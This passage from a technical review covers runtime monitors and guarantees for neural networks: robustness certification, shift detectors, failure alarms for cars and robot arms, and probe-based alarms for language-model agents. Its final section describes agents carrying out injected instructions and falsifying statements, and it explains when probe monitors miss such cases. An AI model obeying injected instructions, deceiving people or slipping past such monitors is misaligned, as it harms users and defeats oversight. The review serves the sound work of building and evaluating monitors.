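Every draw either passes or fails, so the task resembles estimating a robot's failure rate. The Chernoff bound gives a sufficient number of draws in advance:

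$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable error in the share, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of a larger error. For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, the formula gives 738 draws. This number does not depend on the size of the network, but each draw requires a full verification.

The Chernoff bound allows for the worst case, a share of 50%, where the average of pass-or-fail results varies most. If nearly all networks pass or nearly all fail, fewer draws are enough. The Massart bound makes use of this, but it depends on the share that the designer is trying to estimate. Cardelli's team therefore replace the unknown share with a confidence interval, which they recompute after every draw. If the interval's upper end $b$ is below one half, the number of draws is sufficient once

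$$n \ge \frac{2}{9\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{\delta-\alpha}\right)(3b+\varepsilon)\big(3(1-b)-\varepsilon\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability that the interval misses the true share. The last two factors are close to $9b(1-b)$, which becomes small as $b$ approaches zero. A similar formula covers shares near 1.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05, $\alpha$ is 0.025, and no network fails. With an exact confidence interval, the procedure stops after 152 draws instead of the 738 required by the Chernoff bound. If the interval contains one half, the Massart bound requires 936 draws, because part of the permitted error probability goes to the interval. The algorithm uses the smaller of the two bounds. In their experiments, Cardelli and colleagues set both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to 0.075, for which the Chernoff bound requires 292 draws. The Massart bound requires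 at most 171 if the interval lies below 0.1, and at most 181 if it lies above 0.9.

An interval recomputed after every draw has more chances to miss the true value, so the actual error probability could exceed $\delta$. This probably matters little, because the bounds are cautious. If 5% of the networks failed, 152 draws without a failure would happen about 0.04% of the time. A designer who only wants to show that fewer than 5% fail can plan for 59 draws, since the exact failure-rate bound falls below 5% if all 59 pass.

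### Three posteriors, three answers

Cardelli and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout to train Bayesian neural networks to tell handwritten ones from sevens. They tested robustness to changes in a small patch of each of two images, because the verification program was too slow for whole images. As the permitted change grew, the share of robust networks fell smoothly for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational inference. For dropout it fell abruptly from 1 to 0, so nearly all the dropout networks failed at about the same point. The three methods had similar accuracy. The researchers suggest that dropout may underestimate uncertainty when inputs are chosen to cause errors.

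The tests on all ten digits and on two classes of traffic sign used attack algorithms instead of the verification program. These algorithms follow the network's gradient towards inputs that lower its confidence. A failed attack does not prove that no harmful input exists, so the share of truly robust networks may be lower than the share that withstood the attack. On the digits, dropout did well against weak attacks but lost its advantage against strong ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was the most robust method in every traffic-sign test, though in some it was less accurate than the others.

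The estimate took 120 seconds per image on average, so it is too slow to use during operation. It is better suited to choosing between networks before deployment.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that the estimate is probably close to the share of failing networks in the posterior from which the weights were drawn, but that posterior may itself be wrong. The three inference methods gave different shares for the same images, and the guarantee applied to all of them, even though their posteriors cannot all match the true one. The formulas also assume independent draws, but successive positions in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo are correlated, so that method may need more draws than the formulas give.

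The share is also not the probability of error in operation. A network that classifies a seven as a one at every point in the region is perfectly robust there, even though every classification is wrong. A network can also fail the check because of a single harmful point that never occurs in use.

### Robust networks and robust decisions

A deployed Bayesian network usually averages the outputs of many networks sampled from its posterior and chooses the class with the highest average. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes two properties. Probabilistic robustness is the share of the posterior's networks whose outputs stay acceptable throughout a region of inputs. Decision robustness holds if the decision based on the average stays acceptable everywhere in that region.

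A combined decision can be robust even if many of its members are not. Suppose 40 of 100 networks each have a harmful point, but no point is harmful to more than 5 of them. Probabilistic robustness is then 60%, yet the other networks can outvote those 5 at every point. Conversely, suppose 90 networks always give the correct one of two classes a likelihood of 0.55, and the other 10 all give it zero at the same point. The average there is 0.495, so the decision changes even though 90% of the networks are robust.

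The method of Wicker and colleagues aims to compute bounds that are certain to hold for a given posterior. It surrounds each drawn set of weights with a box, which gives a range for every weight. It then computes a range that contains every output the network could produce with any weights in the box and any input in the input region. For example, an input between 2 and 3 and a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 have a product between 1.8 and 3.3. If the final range contains only acceptable outputs, every network in the box is robust, and the box's posterior probability counts towards a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. Boxes in which every network fails give an upper bound.

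For the combined decision, the method averages the worst likelihood in each box and assumes the worst for the rest of the posterior. If the boxes hold 90% of the posterior and the correct class always gets at least 0.8 inside them, the average likelihood of that class is at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, even if it is zero everywhere else. For one photograph of a speed-limit sign, the paper reports a lower bound of 0.81 for all images in which no pixel value changes by more than 2/255. For a nonsense sign, the upper bounds for both classes were below 0.75, so a monitor that rejects predictions below that level would reject every image in the region.

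The largest experiment used 40 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn when another approaches. The team divided the possible encounters into about 1.8 million regions. They called a region safe if more than 98% of the posterior's networks were robust there, and unsafe if fewer than 5% were. They report 74% of regions as safe, 21% unsafe and 6% undecided. The system's ordinary accuracy was 92%, so many of its correct decisions were not shown to be robust.

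These percentages are hard to reconcile with the method as described. The posterior treats the weights as independent, and the team used five boxes per region, each extending 2.5 standard deviations either side of the drawn weights. That range covers at most 98.8% of one weight's distribution, so for a network of about 5,000 weights, a box holds at most 0.988 to the power 5,000 of the total probability. This is practically zero, and five such boxes cannot add up to 98%. Unless the code differs from the description, the variational results need checking before anyone relies on them.

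The results for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo do not have this problem, because the method represents the posterior as a finite list of weight sets and each set counts in full. The gap between the lower and upper bounds on the average likelihood averaged 0.11, but reached 0.72 for a few regions. The bounds are certain only for that list of weight sets, so they are still subject to sampling error if the list represents the true posterior poorly.

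Computing both bounds took 0.073 seconds per region with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.544 seconds with variational inference. On similar hardware, this is fast enough for a small network that makes one decision per second. A designer could also certify every region beforehand, which took 61 hours here, and store the results in a table where the monitor looks up the current region, but camera images have far too many dimensions for such a table.

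An average can also hide rare but severe failures. In *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) draw both weights and changed inputs at random and average only the worst outcomes, such as the worst quarter. Because the inputs come from a chosen distribution, the result does not cover an attacker who looks for the most harmful input. The published error margin is very wide when a network has many outputs. With ten classes and a million samples, its first term alone is about 39 times the diameter of the set of possible outputs. The measured outcome is a single number, and treating it as one should give a much smaller margin.

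### Accuracy on unlabelled data

When a camera is used in fog, its operator may care more about how often the network is currently wrong than about the worst possible pixel change. Measuring this error rate directly requires correct labels, which are rarely available during operation. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) estimates accuracy from the network's confidence, the softmax value of its predicted class.

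Suppose a network has 76% accuracy and 80% average confidence on familiar data, and its average confidence falls to 68% on a new stream. The difference-of-confidences method subtracts the 12-point drop in confidence from the known accuracy and predicts 64% accuracy on the stream. Using 68% as the estimate would ignore the network's overconfidence, which was 4 points on familiar data. The prediction of 64% is correct if the overconfidence stays at 4 points. Since overconfidence often grows on unfamiliar data, a second version of the method fits a straight line that converts drops in confidence into drops in accuracy.

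The team fitted that line on artificial shifts, such as blur and noise added to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They then tested it on other artificial shifts and on natural ones, including video frames, sketches and newly collected photographs. The table shows the average error of the predicted accuracy, in percentage points.

| Prediction | Other artificial shifts | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
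|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays the same | 33 | 23 | 87 |
| Accuracy equals average confidence | 7.6 | 9.2 | 47.6 |
| Difference of confidences, with fitted line | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.9 |

The method carried over well from artificial to natural shifts. Without the fitted line, its error on natural shifts was 7.2 points. The Fréchet distance, which compares the network's internal features on the two data sets, matched the best method on artificial shifts but did worse than plain average confidence on natural ones, a weakness that testing only with added blur and noise would not have revealed.

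ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that people selected because a classifier got them wrong. Networks are often confident about these images, so confidence falls much less than accuracy. Fitting the line on natural shifts reduced the error from 38.9 to 29.3 points, which is still too large to be useful. The method also made predictions worse for two kinds of artificial blur and did not help for a network trained with many artificial corruptions.

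### An interval for the predicted accuracy

Guillory and colleagues report the 5.0-point error with a margin of 1.0 point. This margin describes how precisely they know the average error across networks and data sets, so it can't be used as an interval for the accuracy on the next stream.

Conformal prediction could supply an interval if each shifted data set counted as one calibration example. But the experiment's six natural shifts are too few for a finite 90% interval, and testing twelve networks on the same six shifts does not produce 72 independent examples. The new shift would also have to be exchangeable with the old ones, and a set of images selected to fool the network would not be.

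Chance adds further uncertainty in a short window. Even if the operator knew the long-run accuracy was 64%, the accuracy in a window of 100 independent inputs would fall within about 9 points of 64% in about 95% of such windows. With 1,000 inputs, it would fall within about 3 points equally often.

About 60 correctly labelled inputs, chosen at random from the stream, would estimate the network's accuracy as well as the confidence method does, with an average error of 5 points. They would also give a valid interval without any assumption about the kind of shift. The confidence method is therefore most useful when labels arrive late or never. It is easy to run online because it needs only a running average of numbers that the network already produces.

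### An alarm for shifted data

Sometimes a warning that the data have changed is enough. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) use familiar data to set ten confidence thresholds, each of which a known share of inputs (40%, for example) should exceed. The detector measures the share of inputs in a new window that exceed each threshold and raises an alarm if the shares are too low.

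Once the thresholds are set, the detector no longer needs the familiar data. In a simulated test with a million reference images, it took 0.47 milliseconds per decision, compared with 95.3 seconds for the most accurate competing method. With windows of 50 images, it had a more than 90% chance of ranking a shifted window above an unshifted one for all three networks tested.

This ranking measure does not show whether the alarm's stated false-alarm rate is correct. That rate is probably wrong, because the statistical test treats the ten comparisons for each input as separate evidence although all ten depend on the same confidence value. A designer should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on fresh windows of familiar data. The alarm also does not estimate accuracy, so it cannot distinguish a harmless change from a dangerous one.

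### Violations among inputs already seen

Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, describe Clemont, a tool that checks robustness without prediction. It stores every input with the network's output. When a new input arrives, it searches for earlier inputs within a set distance that received a clearly different output. If it finds any, it raises an alarm and lists them for a person to inspect. The same check can reveal when a lending model treats two nearly identical applicants differently.

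This check compares two recorded input-output pairs, so there is nothing to estimate and it needs no forecast interval, calibration set or exchangeability assumption. With the tool's exact search methods, every alarm corresponds to a real violation of the chosen rule, and the tool finds every violation among the stored inputs. An alarm proves that the network is not robust on all possible inputs, but the absence of alarms does not prove that it is robust, because pairs that violate the rule may not have occurred yet.

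The rule can still be a poor guide to errors. Two similar inputs may correctly have different labels if they lie on opposite sides of a real boundary between classes. The rule also raises no alarm when the network makes the same mistake on both inputs. Gupta's team included deliberately altered images in the image tests, so close pairs were probably much more common than among unrelated photographs.

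For some image tests, the tool measures distance with a second network that represents each image's content. Under most kinds of corruption, the number of violations fell as severity increased. Gupta and colleagues suspect this happened because badly corrupted images no longer counted as similar to the originals. Such a monitor could therefore raise fewer alarms as rain gets heavier, even while the network makes more mistakes.

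The tool's speed depends on the number of stored inputs and their dimensions, and hardly at all on the network's size. For images with about 150,000 values, each decision takes between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, even when the network has over 350 million parameters. That is fast enough for loan applications, but too slow for full-size video at many frames per second. The tool ran on laptops with 8 GB of memory for smaller inputs, but required machines with 256 GB for the large images.

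The search also slows down as the history grows. To limit the slowdown, the tool searches older inputs through a periodically rebuilt index and compares each new input directly with the most recent ones. It can also divide the dimensions among several processors if two inputs count as close only when they are close in every dimension. An operator could save more time by deleting old inputs, but the monitor would miss any violation involving them.

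## Failure warnings for driving networks and robot policies

Weiss and Tonella compared uncertainty measures as alarms for image classifiers. They call a monitor that raises these alarms a supervisor, and a classifier's supervisor can assess each image separately. When a network steers a car or a robot arm, one poor output often does no harm, and a failure builds up over many steps. The monitor has to warn while there is still time to act, and each step adds another chance of a false alarm.

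### Dropout and ensembles in a simulated car

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles as early warnings for a network that keeps a simulated car in its lane at 30 mph. The network turns each camera image into a steering angle and was trained on about 32,000 images of sunny drives. The uncertainty score is the variance of the steering angles across repeated dropout runs or across ensemble members.

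The test data contained 265 failures in which the car left the track. Some happened in darkness or extreme weather, some in milder rain, fog or snow, and some on sunny drives by networks with deliberately introduced faults. Grewal and colleagues set the alarm threshold without using any failures:

1. Divide sunny drives into short windows and keep the highest score in each.
2. Fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to these scores.
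3. Choose the threshold that a small share of sunny windows should exceed according to the fitted curve.

They tried shares from 5% down to 0.001%. A conformal threshold at 0.001% would need at least 99,999 calibration windows. The fitted curve gives a threshold from far fewer windows, but only by assuming how scores are distributed at levels so high that the data contain hardly any.

The table shows averages over the three kinds of failure. SelfOracle is an older monitor that checks how well a second network can reconstruct the camera image, and ThirdEye uses maps of the driving network's attention.

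| Monitor | Failures detected 1 s before (%) | Failures detected 3 s before (%) | Alarms that were correct (%) | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 runs | 98 | 83 | 37 | 13.6 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100 | 84 | 78 | 2.5 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 84 | 96 | 17.7 |
| SelfOracle | 94 | 64 | 60 | 12.8 |
| ThirdEye | 93 | 82 | 24 | – |

Deep ensembles did best, with warnings that were more often correct than those of dropout. The small ensemble also needed less time per image than any other monitor, while ThirdEye was about 100 times slower than the ensembles. According to earlier work with the same simulator, three seconds is enough to prevent a failure at this speed.

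Raising the number of dropout runs from 32 to 128 did not make the alarms more accurate. More runs give a more precise estimate of the spread of the steering angles, so the alarms' accuracy was probably limited by the spread itself, not by how precisely it was estimated.

In extreme conditions, the ensemble of 50 detected most failures without false alarms, but only 42% of the alarms from the ensembles of 5 and 10 were correct, or about 1.4 false alarms for every failure detected. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms", even with relatively few models. The paper gives no false-alarm rate per window or per drive. It mentions only one sunny run for each kind of test and appears to use these runs both to set the thresholds and to count false alarms, which would make the counts too low. The team also chose each method's threshold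 level after comparing results on the test data.

The failures came from existing recordings, but the networks that supplied the uncertainty scores were newly trained, so the ensemble probably scored images from a car that another network was steering. Its score would show that a scene was unfamiliar or that the car was in an unusual position, but not that the driving network was uncertain. In deployment, the ensemble would steer the car and have to predict its own failures.

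### Two monitors for robot arms

Monitors for robot arms must handle longer and more varied tasks. In two papers from 2026, the arms are controlled by vision-language-action models. These networks take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl", and output movements, so they serve as the robot's policy, the part that chooses its movements. Both papers train a separate network to produce a failure score, using recorded runs labelled only as successes or failures, with no record of when a run went wrong.

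Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use a small LSTM to compute a failure score from the policy's internal activations. Many steps of a failed run are normal, so labelling every step as a failure would give the LSTM wrong labels. The training loss instead requires the highest score in a failed run to exceed the highest score in a successful one. A second term finds the sharpest rise in a failed run's score and pushes the average score after it above the average before it.

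*REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, ReAP, that uses two scores. A detector scores the current camera images, and a predictor estimates how risky the scene will look after the robot carries out its next planned movements. ReAP raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold. Replacing the planned movements with movements from another run of the same task made the predictor's warnings worse, which shows that the predictor uses the planned movements.

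Neither score is a probability of failure, so the threshold decides what an alarm means.

### Alarms per step and alarms per run

Suppose a designer sets the threshold so that 5% of the steps in successful runs exceed it. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a successful run of 100 steps would be

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%.$$

To keep this chance at 5%, the designer would have to let only about 0.05% of steps exceed the threshold. The driving thresholds have the same problem. If 1% of one-second windows trigger an alarm, 95% of five-minute drives would contain at least one alarm, again assuming the windows are independent.

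Neighbouring scores are usually similar, so the real figure is lower than the formula gives, but it can still be high. Liu and colleagues compared a threshold calibrated separately at each point in time with one calibrated on whole runs. They do not tabulate false-alarm rates for this test, but the rates follow from two scores that they report. Let $T$ be the average time of the first alarm in failed runs, as a share of the run's length, with a missed failure counted as 1. Their time-weighted accuracy $W$ is the average of $1-T$ and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Therefore

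$$\text{false-alarm rate} = 2 - 2W - T.$$

For the detector on runs by OpenVLA, one of the robot policies, calibration at each point gives $W = 0.574$ and $T = 0.147$. The detector therefore raised false alarms in about 70% of successful runs, although the permitted rates averaged 15%. Calibration on whole runs reduced the false alarm rate to 21%, but the detector then found 70% of failures instead of 94%, and found them later.

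### A threshold that changes during the run

A constant threshold is awkward even when the designer calibrates it on whole runs, because scores in successful runs are naturally higher at difficult moments such as grasping. Functional conformal prediction treats the whole curve of scores as one example and produces a threshold that changes over time:

1. Take successful runs that played no part in training and divide them into two groups. Both papers put about 30% in the first group and 70% in the second.
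2. In the first group, compute the typical score at each time step, $\mu_t$, as an average over runs.
3. In the same group, find the usual spread $\sigma_t$, which is the largest distance from the average at that step after leaving out the most unusual runs.
4. For each run in the second group, find the largest scaled deviation above the average, $D = \max_t\,(s_t - \mu_t)/\sigma_t$, where $s_t$ is the run's score.
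5. Sort these values and take the one at the conformal rank, $h$. The threshold at each step is $\mu_t + h\,\sigma_t$.

Here is an invented example with only three moments:

| | Reaching | Grasping | Placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Usual spread | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| One run's score | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Its scaled deviation | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Threshold with $h = 1.5$ | 0.175 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

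This run's largest scaled deviation is 1.0. With 19 runs in the second group and a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, $h$ is the 18th smallest of the 19 values. If $h$ is 1.5, a score of 0.40 raises an alarm during placing but not during grasping.

A run raises an alarm if and only if its largest scaled deviation is at least $h$. Each run therefore contributes one number, and the ranking argument for split conformal prediction applies to these numbers. If the new successful run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, it has at most a 10% chance of raising any alarm, regardless of how many steps it has or how strongly those steps depend on each other.

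Runs differ in length, so the designer has to align them. Park and colleagues extend shorter runs by repeating their last score. Liu and colleagues' detector worked best when it rescaled time by the average length of successful runs.

Changing the threshold over time improved failure warnings much more for the policy π0 than for OpenVLA. On tasks new to the monitor, Park and colleagues got a balanced accuracy of 89.2% for π0 with the changing threshold and 70.3% with a constant conformal one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without a false alarm, so guessing would give 50%. For OpenVLA, the changing threshold gave 83.4% and the constant one 83.3%.

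### How few runs set the threshold

With few calibration runs, the true false-alarm rate can be far from the permitted rate. Park and colleagues had 12 calibration runs for each of two groups of familiar tasks on their real robot. Even if all 12 were successful, only about 8 would determine $h$. At a permitted rate of 15%, $h$ is then the largest of the 8 values. Averaged over possible calibrations, the false-alarm rate is about 11%, but one calibration in 20 would give a true rate above 31%.

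Liu and colleagues use the plain quantile of the deviations, which can be slightly lower than the value at the conformal rank, and acknowledge that their threshold has no finite-sample guarantee. The difference matters most when there are few calibration runs. They had 20 for two of their three real-robot tasks, so functional calibration would use about 14 to set $h$. A new successful run has a 1 in 15 (6.7%) chance of exceeding the largest of 14 values, so functional calibration could not guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate.

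### Hide-and-Seek on familiar and new tasks

Park and colleagues tested their monitor on two simulated task collections, LIBERO-10 and VLABench, and on a real arm that moved cubes and kitchen objects. In each simulated collection, they trained on seven tasks and held out three as new tasks. On the real arm, each group had three familiar tasks and one new one.

The paper compares its method with 12 others. Of these, the table includes only SAFE-MLP, an earlier failure classifier that was usually the strongest of the 12. Each cell gives balanced accuracy on familiar tasks, then on new tasks, averaged over permitted false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%.

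| Policy and tasks | Hide-and-Seek (%) | SAFE-MLP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 85.2 / 83.4 | 82.3 / 77.5 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 88.5 / 89.2 | 87.0 / 80.1 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 85.6 / 71.3 | 78.8 / 64.1 |
| π0.5, real cubes | 96.6 / 91.4 | 99.2 / 79.7 |
| π0.5, real kitchen | 96.8 / 97.2 | 78.4 / 87.8 |

Hide-and-Seek did better on new tasks in every row. SAFE-MLP beat it on the familiar cube tasks, although Park and colleagues write that Hide-and-Seek consistently outperforms all baselines.

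Balanced accuracy does not show the two error rates separately. For π0, they can be estimated from a second score that weights successes and failures by their frequency, assuming that the new tasks have the same success rate as the whole collection, 84.2%. On that assumption, the monitor detected about 85% of failures and raised false alarms in about 7% of successful runs. The split is less certain for VLABench, but a balanced accuracy of 71.3% means that on new tasks the monitor either raised false alarms in more than 20% of successful runs, which is above the average permitted rate, or detected at most 63% of failures.

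The thresholds for new tasks came from successful runs on familiar ones. Park and colleagues concede that exchangeability therefore holds only approximately, but note that successful runs scored similarly on both kinds of task. That is reasonable evidence for these collections. But runs of the same task resemble each other, so seven tasks provide much less evidence about an eighth than one would expect from the total number of runs.

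Uncertainty measures did poorly in these tests. For OpenVLA, the probabilities the policy assigned to its own movements gave balanced accuracies of 49% to 53%, about the same as guessing. Methods that sample ten movements at each step and measure their disagreement reached 55% to 67% on the familiar tasks. These results do not contradict the driving experiment. Sampling several movements from one policy measures how varied its choices are, which does not necessarily signal failure, since a robot may have several good ways to pick up a cup. Neither robot paper tested a deep ensemble of policies. The failure classifiers also had an advantage over the sampling methods because they learned from failed runs.

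On LIBERO-10, the warnings came shortly before the failures began, by 2% to 8% of the run's length on average, counting only failures that the monitor detected. GPT-5.2, a language model, marked the start of each failure from video. Four researchers agreed with its choice in 90.7% of their ratings, but they saw the choice before judging it, which probably raised the agreement.

### ReAP and the cost of two alarms

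Liu and colleagues tested ReAP with four policies, two on LIBERO-10 and two on selections of eight tasks from RoboTwin, a collection of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. The table gives detection rates and false-alarm rates per successful run, calculated from their reported scores. FIPER measures how unfamiliar the scene is and how much sampled movements differ, and combines the two. The permitted false-alarm rates averaged 15%, which for ReAP applies to each of its two scores.

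| Policy | ReAP: detection / false alarms (%) | FIPER: detection / false alarms (%) | SAFE-MLP: detection / false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81 / 27 | 69 / 7 | 49 / 12 |
| π0 | 78 / 5 | 85 / 12 | 84 / 11 |
| π0.5 | 86 / 29 | 85 / 22 | 55 / 22 |
| Fast-WAM | 66 / 11 | 52 / 33 | 30 / 18 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that ReAP has the highest time-weighted accuracy for all four policies. But for three of them another method has a higher balanced accuracy, and for OpenVLA and π0.5 ReAP raises a false alarm in more than a quarter of successful runs. ReAP's main advantage is early warning. On OpenVLA, its alarms came on average 8% of the run's length before the failure started, while FIPER's came 49% of the run's length after. An operator might accept ReAP's extra false alarms if there is still time to correct the robot.

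The false-alarm rates are high partly because the combined monitor raises an alarm when either of its two scores does. If each score has at most a 15% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm can be as high as 30%. In one set of OpenVLA results at the 15% level, the predictor raised false alarms in 13 of 75 successful runs and the detector in 14. Both did so in 6 of those runs, so the combined monitor raised false alarms in 21, or 28%. It also detected 62 of 75 failures, compared with 58 for the predictor alone and 45 for the detector alone. Requiring both alarms would have reduced the false alarms to 6 but detected only 41 failures.

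A designer could use both scores without doubling the limit by splitting the permitted rate between them. A less cautious method is to set a single $h$ from the larger of the two scaled deviations in each calibration run, much as Hoxha and colleagues do for combined requirements.

The comparison with SAFE-MLP depends on how Liu and colleagues trained it. They replaced its original labels, which mark every step of a failed run as a failure, with labels that rise steadily from 0 to 1. On OpenVLA, the version with the original labels detected 67% of failures and raised false alarms in 8% of successful runs. Both figures are better than those for the version in the table. However, its alarms came on average 89% of the way through the run, leaving little time to intervene.

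Such late detections may be partly due to the length of failed runs. Failed LIBERO-10 runs in this data set last 535 frames, apparently the time limit, while a successful run can end as soon as the robot finishes. A timer that raised an alarm once a run had lasted longer than nearly all successful ones would detect every such failure, but neither paper includes a timer as a baseline. Time-weighted accuracy gives less credit for late alarms, so it is the safer score for comparing these monitors.

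On a real two-armed robot, ReAP had balanced accuracies of 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. FIPER matched it on the cubes, and two other methods came within one percentage point of it on the plates. Each task had 40 test runs, which is too few to rank the leading methods. ReAP is fast enough for live use, since the detector took 10 milliseconds per decision and the predictor added 14 milliseconds to the policy's own computing time.

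New tasks were much harder. Liu and colleagues trained on seven LIBERO-10 tasks and tested on three others, but calibrated the thresholds on successful runs of those three, which is a better basis than familiar tasks. Balanced accuracy was still only 67.7%, with a standard deviation of 7 points over three repetitions, while a method that measures only the unfamiliarity of a run reached 66.1%. Calibration can set a suitable threshold for a new task, but it can't separate failed runs from successful ones if their scores overlap. Park and colleagues report better results on new tasks with the same policy, but the two papers used different runs, tasks and permitted rates, so their figures don't show which monitor transfers better.

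### When failures are rare

In these tests, between a sixth and three fifths of all runs failed. A factory robot should fail far less often, so a larger share of its alarms would be false, even with the same detection and false-alarm rates.

Suppose 1% of runs fail, and a monitor detects 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successful runs. In 10,000 runs there are 100 failures, of which it detects 90. The other 9,900 runs produce 495 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

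$$\frac{90}{90 + 495} \approx 15\%.$$

About 11 of every 13 alarms are false, even though the monitor meets its promised false-alarm rate of 5%. Benchmark results look much better because failures are common in the test runs. In one set of π0 results, 51 of ReAP's 54 alarms were real, but 60 of the 150 test runs had failed. If only 1% of runs failed and the error rates stayed the same, about 20% of its alarms would be real. For OpenVLA, 3% would be real.

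An alarm that is correct 15% of the time can still be useful, because the failure rate is 1% across all runs and only about 0.1% in runs without an alarm. Catching 90 failures in 10,000 runs may justify 585 pauses if the robot only waits while a person looks at a camera image, but probably not if every alarm stops a production line for an hour.

For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, false alarms would have to fall to about 0.9% of successful runs. Functional conformal prediction would then need at least 109 successful runs in the second group, more than either paper had. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms would also miss more failures, so the detection rate would probably fall below 90%.

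### No limit on missed failures

Functional conformal prediction sets its threshold using only successful runs, so its guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies the guarantee. If the limit is 5%, so does a monitor that raises an alarm at random in 5% of runs, which detects only 5% of failures.

Real monitors can come close to this. On the Fast-WAM tasks, an LSTM version of SAFE raised false alarms in only about 4% of successful runs, well within the average permitted rate of 15%, but it missed 68% of failures. Its calibration runs could not have revealed the high miss rate, because none of them failed.

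Detection rates therefore have to come from tests on failed runs, and they apply only to similar failures. A designer who wants a guarantee against missed failures can calibrate on failed runs instead, as the flight-test monitor does. A 5% limit on missed failures requires at least 19 failed runs, which would take about 1,900 runs to collect if 1% fail. Calibrating on failed runs gives the highest acceptable threshold, while calibrating on successful runs gives the lowest. If the lowest is above the highest, no threshold satisfies both limits, and the designer needs a score that separates failures from successes more clearly.

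## Alarms for language-model agents

A language-model agent uses tools, such as an email account or a web browser, to carry out tasks. It can make mistakes, or obey an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a page it reads. Many monitors for these agents use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, much as Park and colleagues' robot monitor does. Developers train the probe on labelled examples, and a higher score means that the current output or action is more likely to be unwanted. Probes add little computation because the model already computes the activations.

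### Good rankings and poor alarms

Researchers usually summarise a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If 5 of 100 good cases score above every bad case and the other 95 score below them all, the AUROC is 0.95. An operator who accepts 5 false alarms can then detect every bad case, but one who accepts only 4 detects none.

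The detection rate of a real probe can depend almost as strongly on the false-alarm limit. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified statements by an agent had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the runs with falsification when false alarms were limited to 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when they were limited to 1%.

A probe may also detect something other than the failure the operator cares about. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted errors in chains of arithmetic. Their probes detected the corrupted text almost perfectly but could not predict whether the model's final answer would be wrong.

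Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, examined how to turn such scores into alarms on four data sets:

| Data | What the monitor predicts | One alarm unit | Units for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether an input is high-stakes | Input | 69 |
| LASR | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | Request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | Whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent will carry out an injected instruction | Security case, tried ten times | 100 |
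| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a Qwen2.5-7B browser agent will fail its task | Task template | 23 |

For the two agent data sets, Gao fixed the whole procedure before seeing any test results. The other two analyses are retrospective.

### What counts as one alarm

A designer can count alarms per token, per step, per attempt or per task. If a person reviews each task that triggers an alarm, the rate per task determines the workload. As with robot runs, a low false-alarm rate per attempt can become a high rate per task. With ten safe attempts per task, a 5% rate per attempt can mean a false alarm in anything from 5% to 50% of tasks, depending on how often false alarms occur together in the same task.

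An AgentDojo case combines a user's task with an injected instruction. The agent may obey the instruction on some attempts and ignore it on others, so for each case Gao takes the highest score among the safe attempts and the highest among the unsafe ones. A false alarm occurs if the highest safe score exceeds the threshold, and a detection occurs if the highest unsafe score does. Of the 82 test cases, 31 had both safe and unsafe attempts, so they count towards both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate.

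The choice of unit changes the results considerably. With one attempt per case and a 5% limit on false alarms, a monitor that reads only the visible text detected 5 of 14 unsafe cases. With ten attempts per case and a new threshold, it detected 2 of 38 unsafe cases. Neither figure applies to an agent that stops at its first alarm, because stopping prevents the later attempts.

### A threshold with 95% confidence

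Split conformal prediction limits the average false-alarm rate over many possible calibration sets. Gao wants 95% confidence that the rate stays within the limit for the one set the designer actually has:

1. For each calibration unit with a safe outcome, keep the highest safe score.
2. Sort these $m$ scores from the highest down, and consider the $r$-th as a threshold.
3. Compute a 95% upper bound on the share of future safe units above it, using the 95% quantile of a Beta($r$, $m-r+1$) distribution.
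4. Choose the largest $r$ whose bound is within the limit.

With 100 scores and a 10% limit on false alarms, this method selects the 5th highest score, whose bound is 8.9%. Split conformal prediction would use the 10th highest. The higher threshold gives extra confidence, but it uses only about half of the permitted false alarms and so loses some detections.

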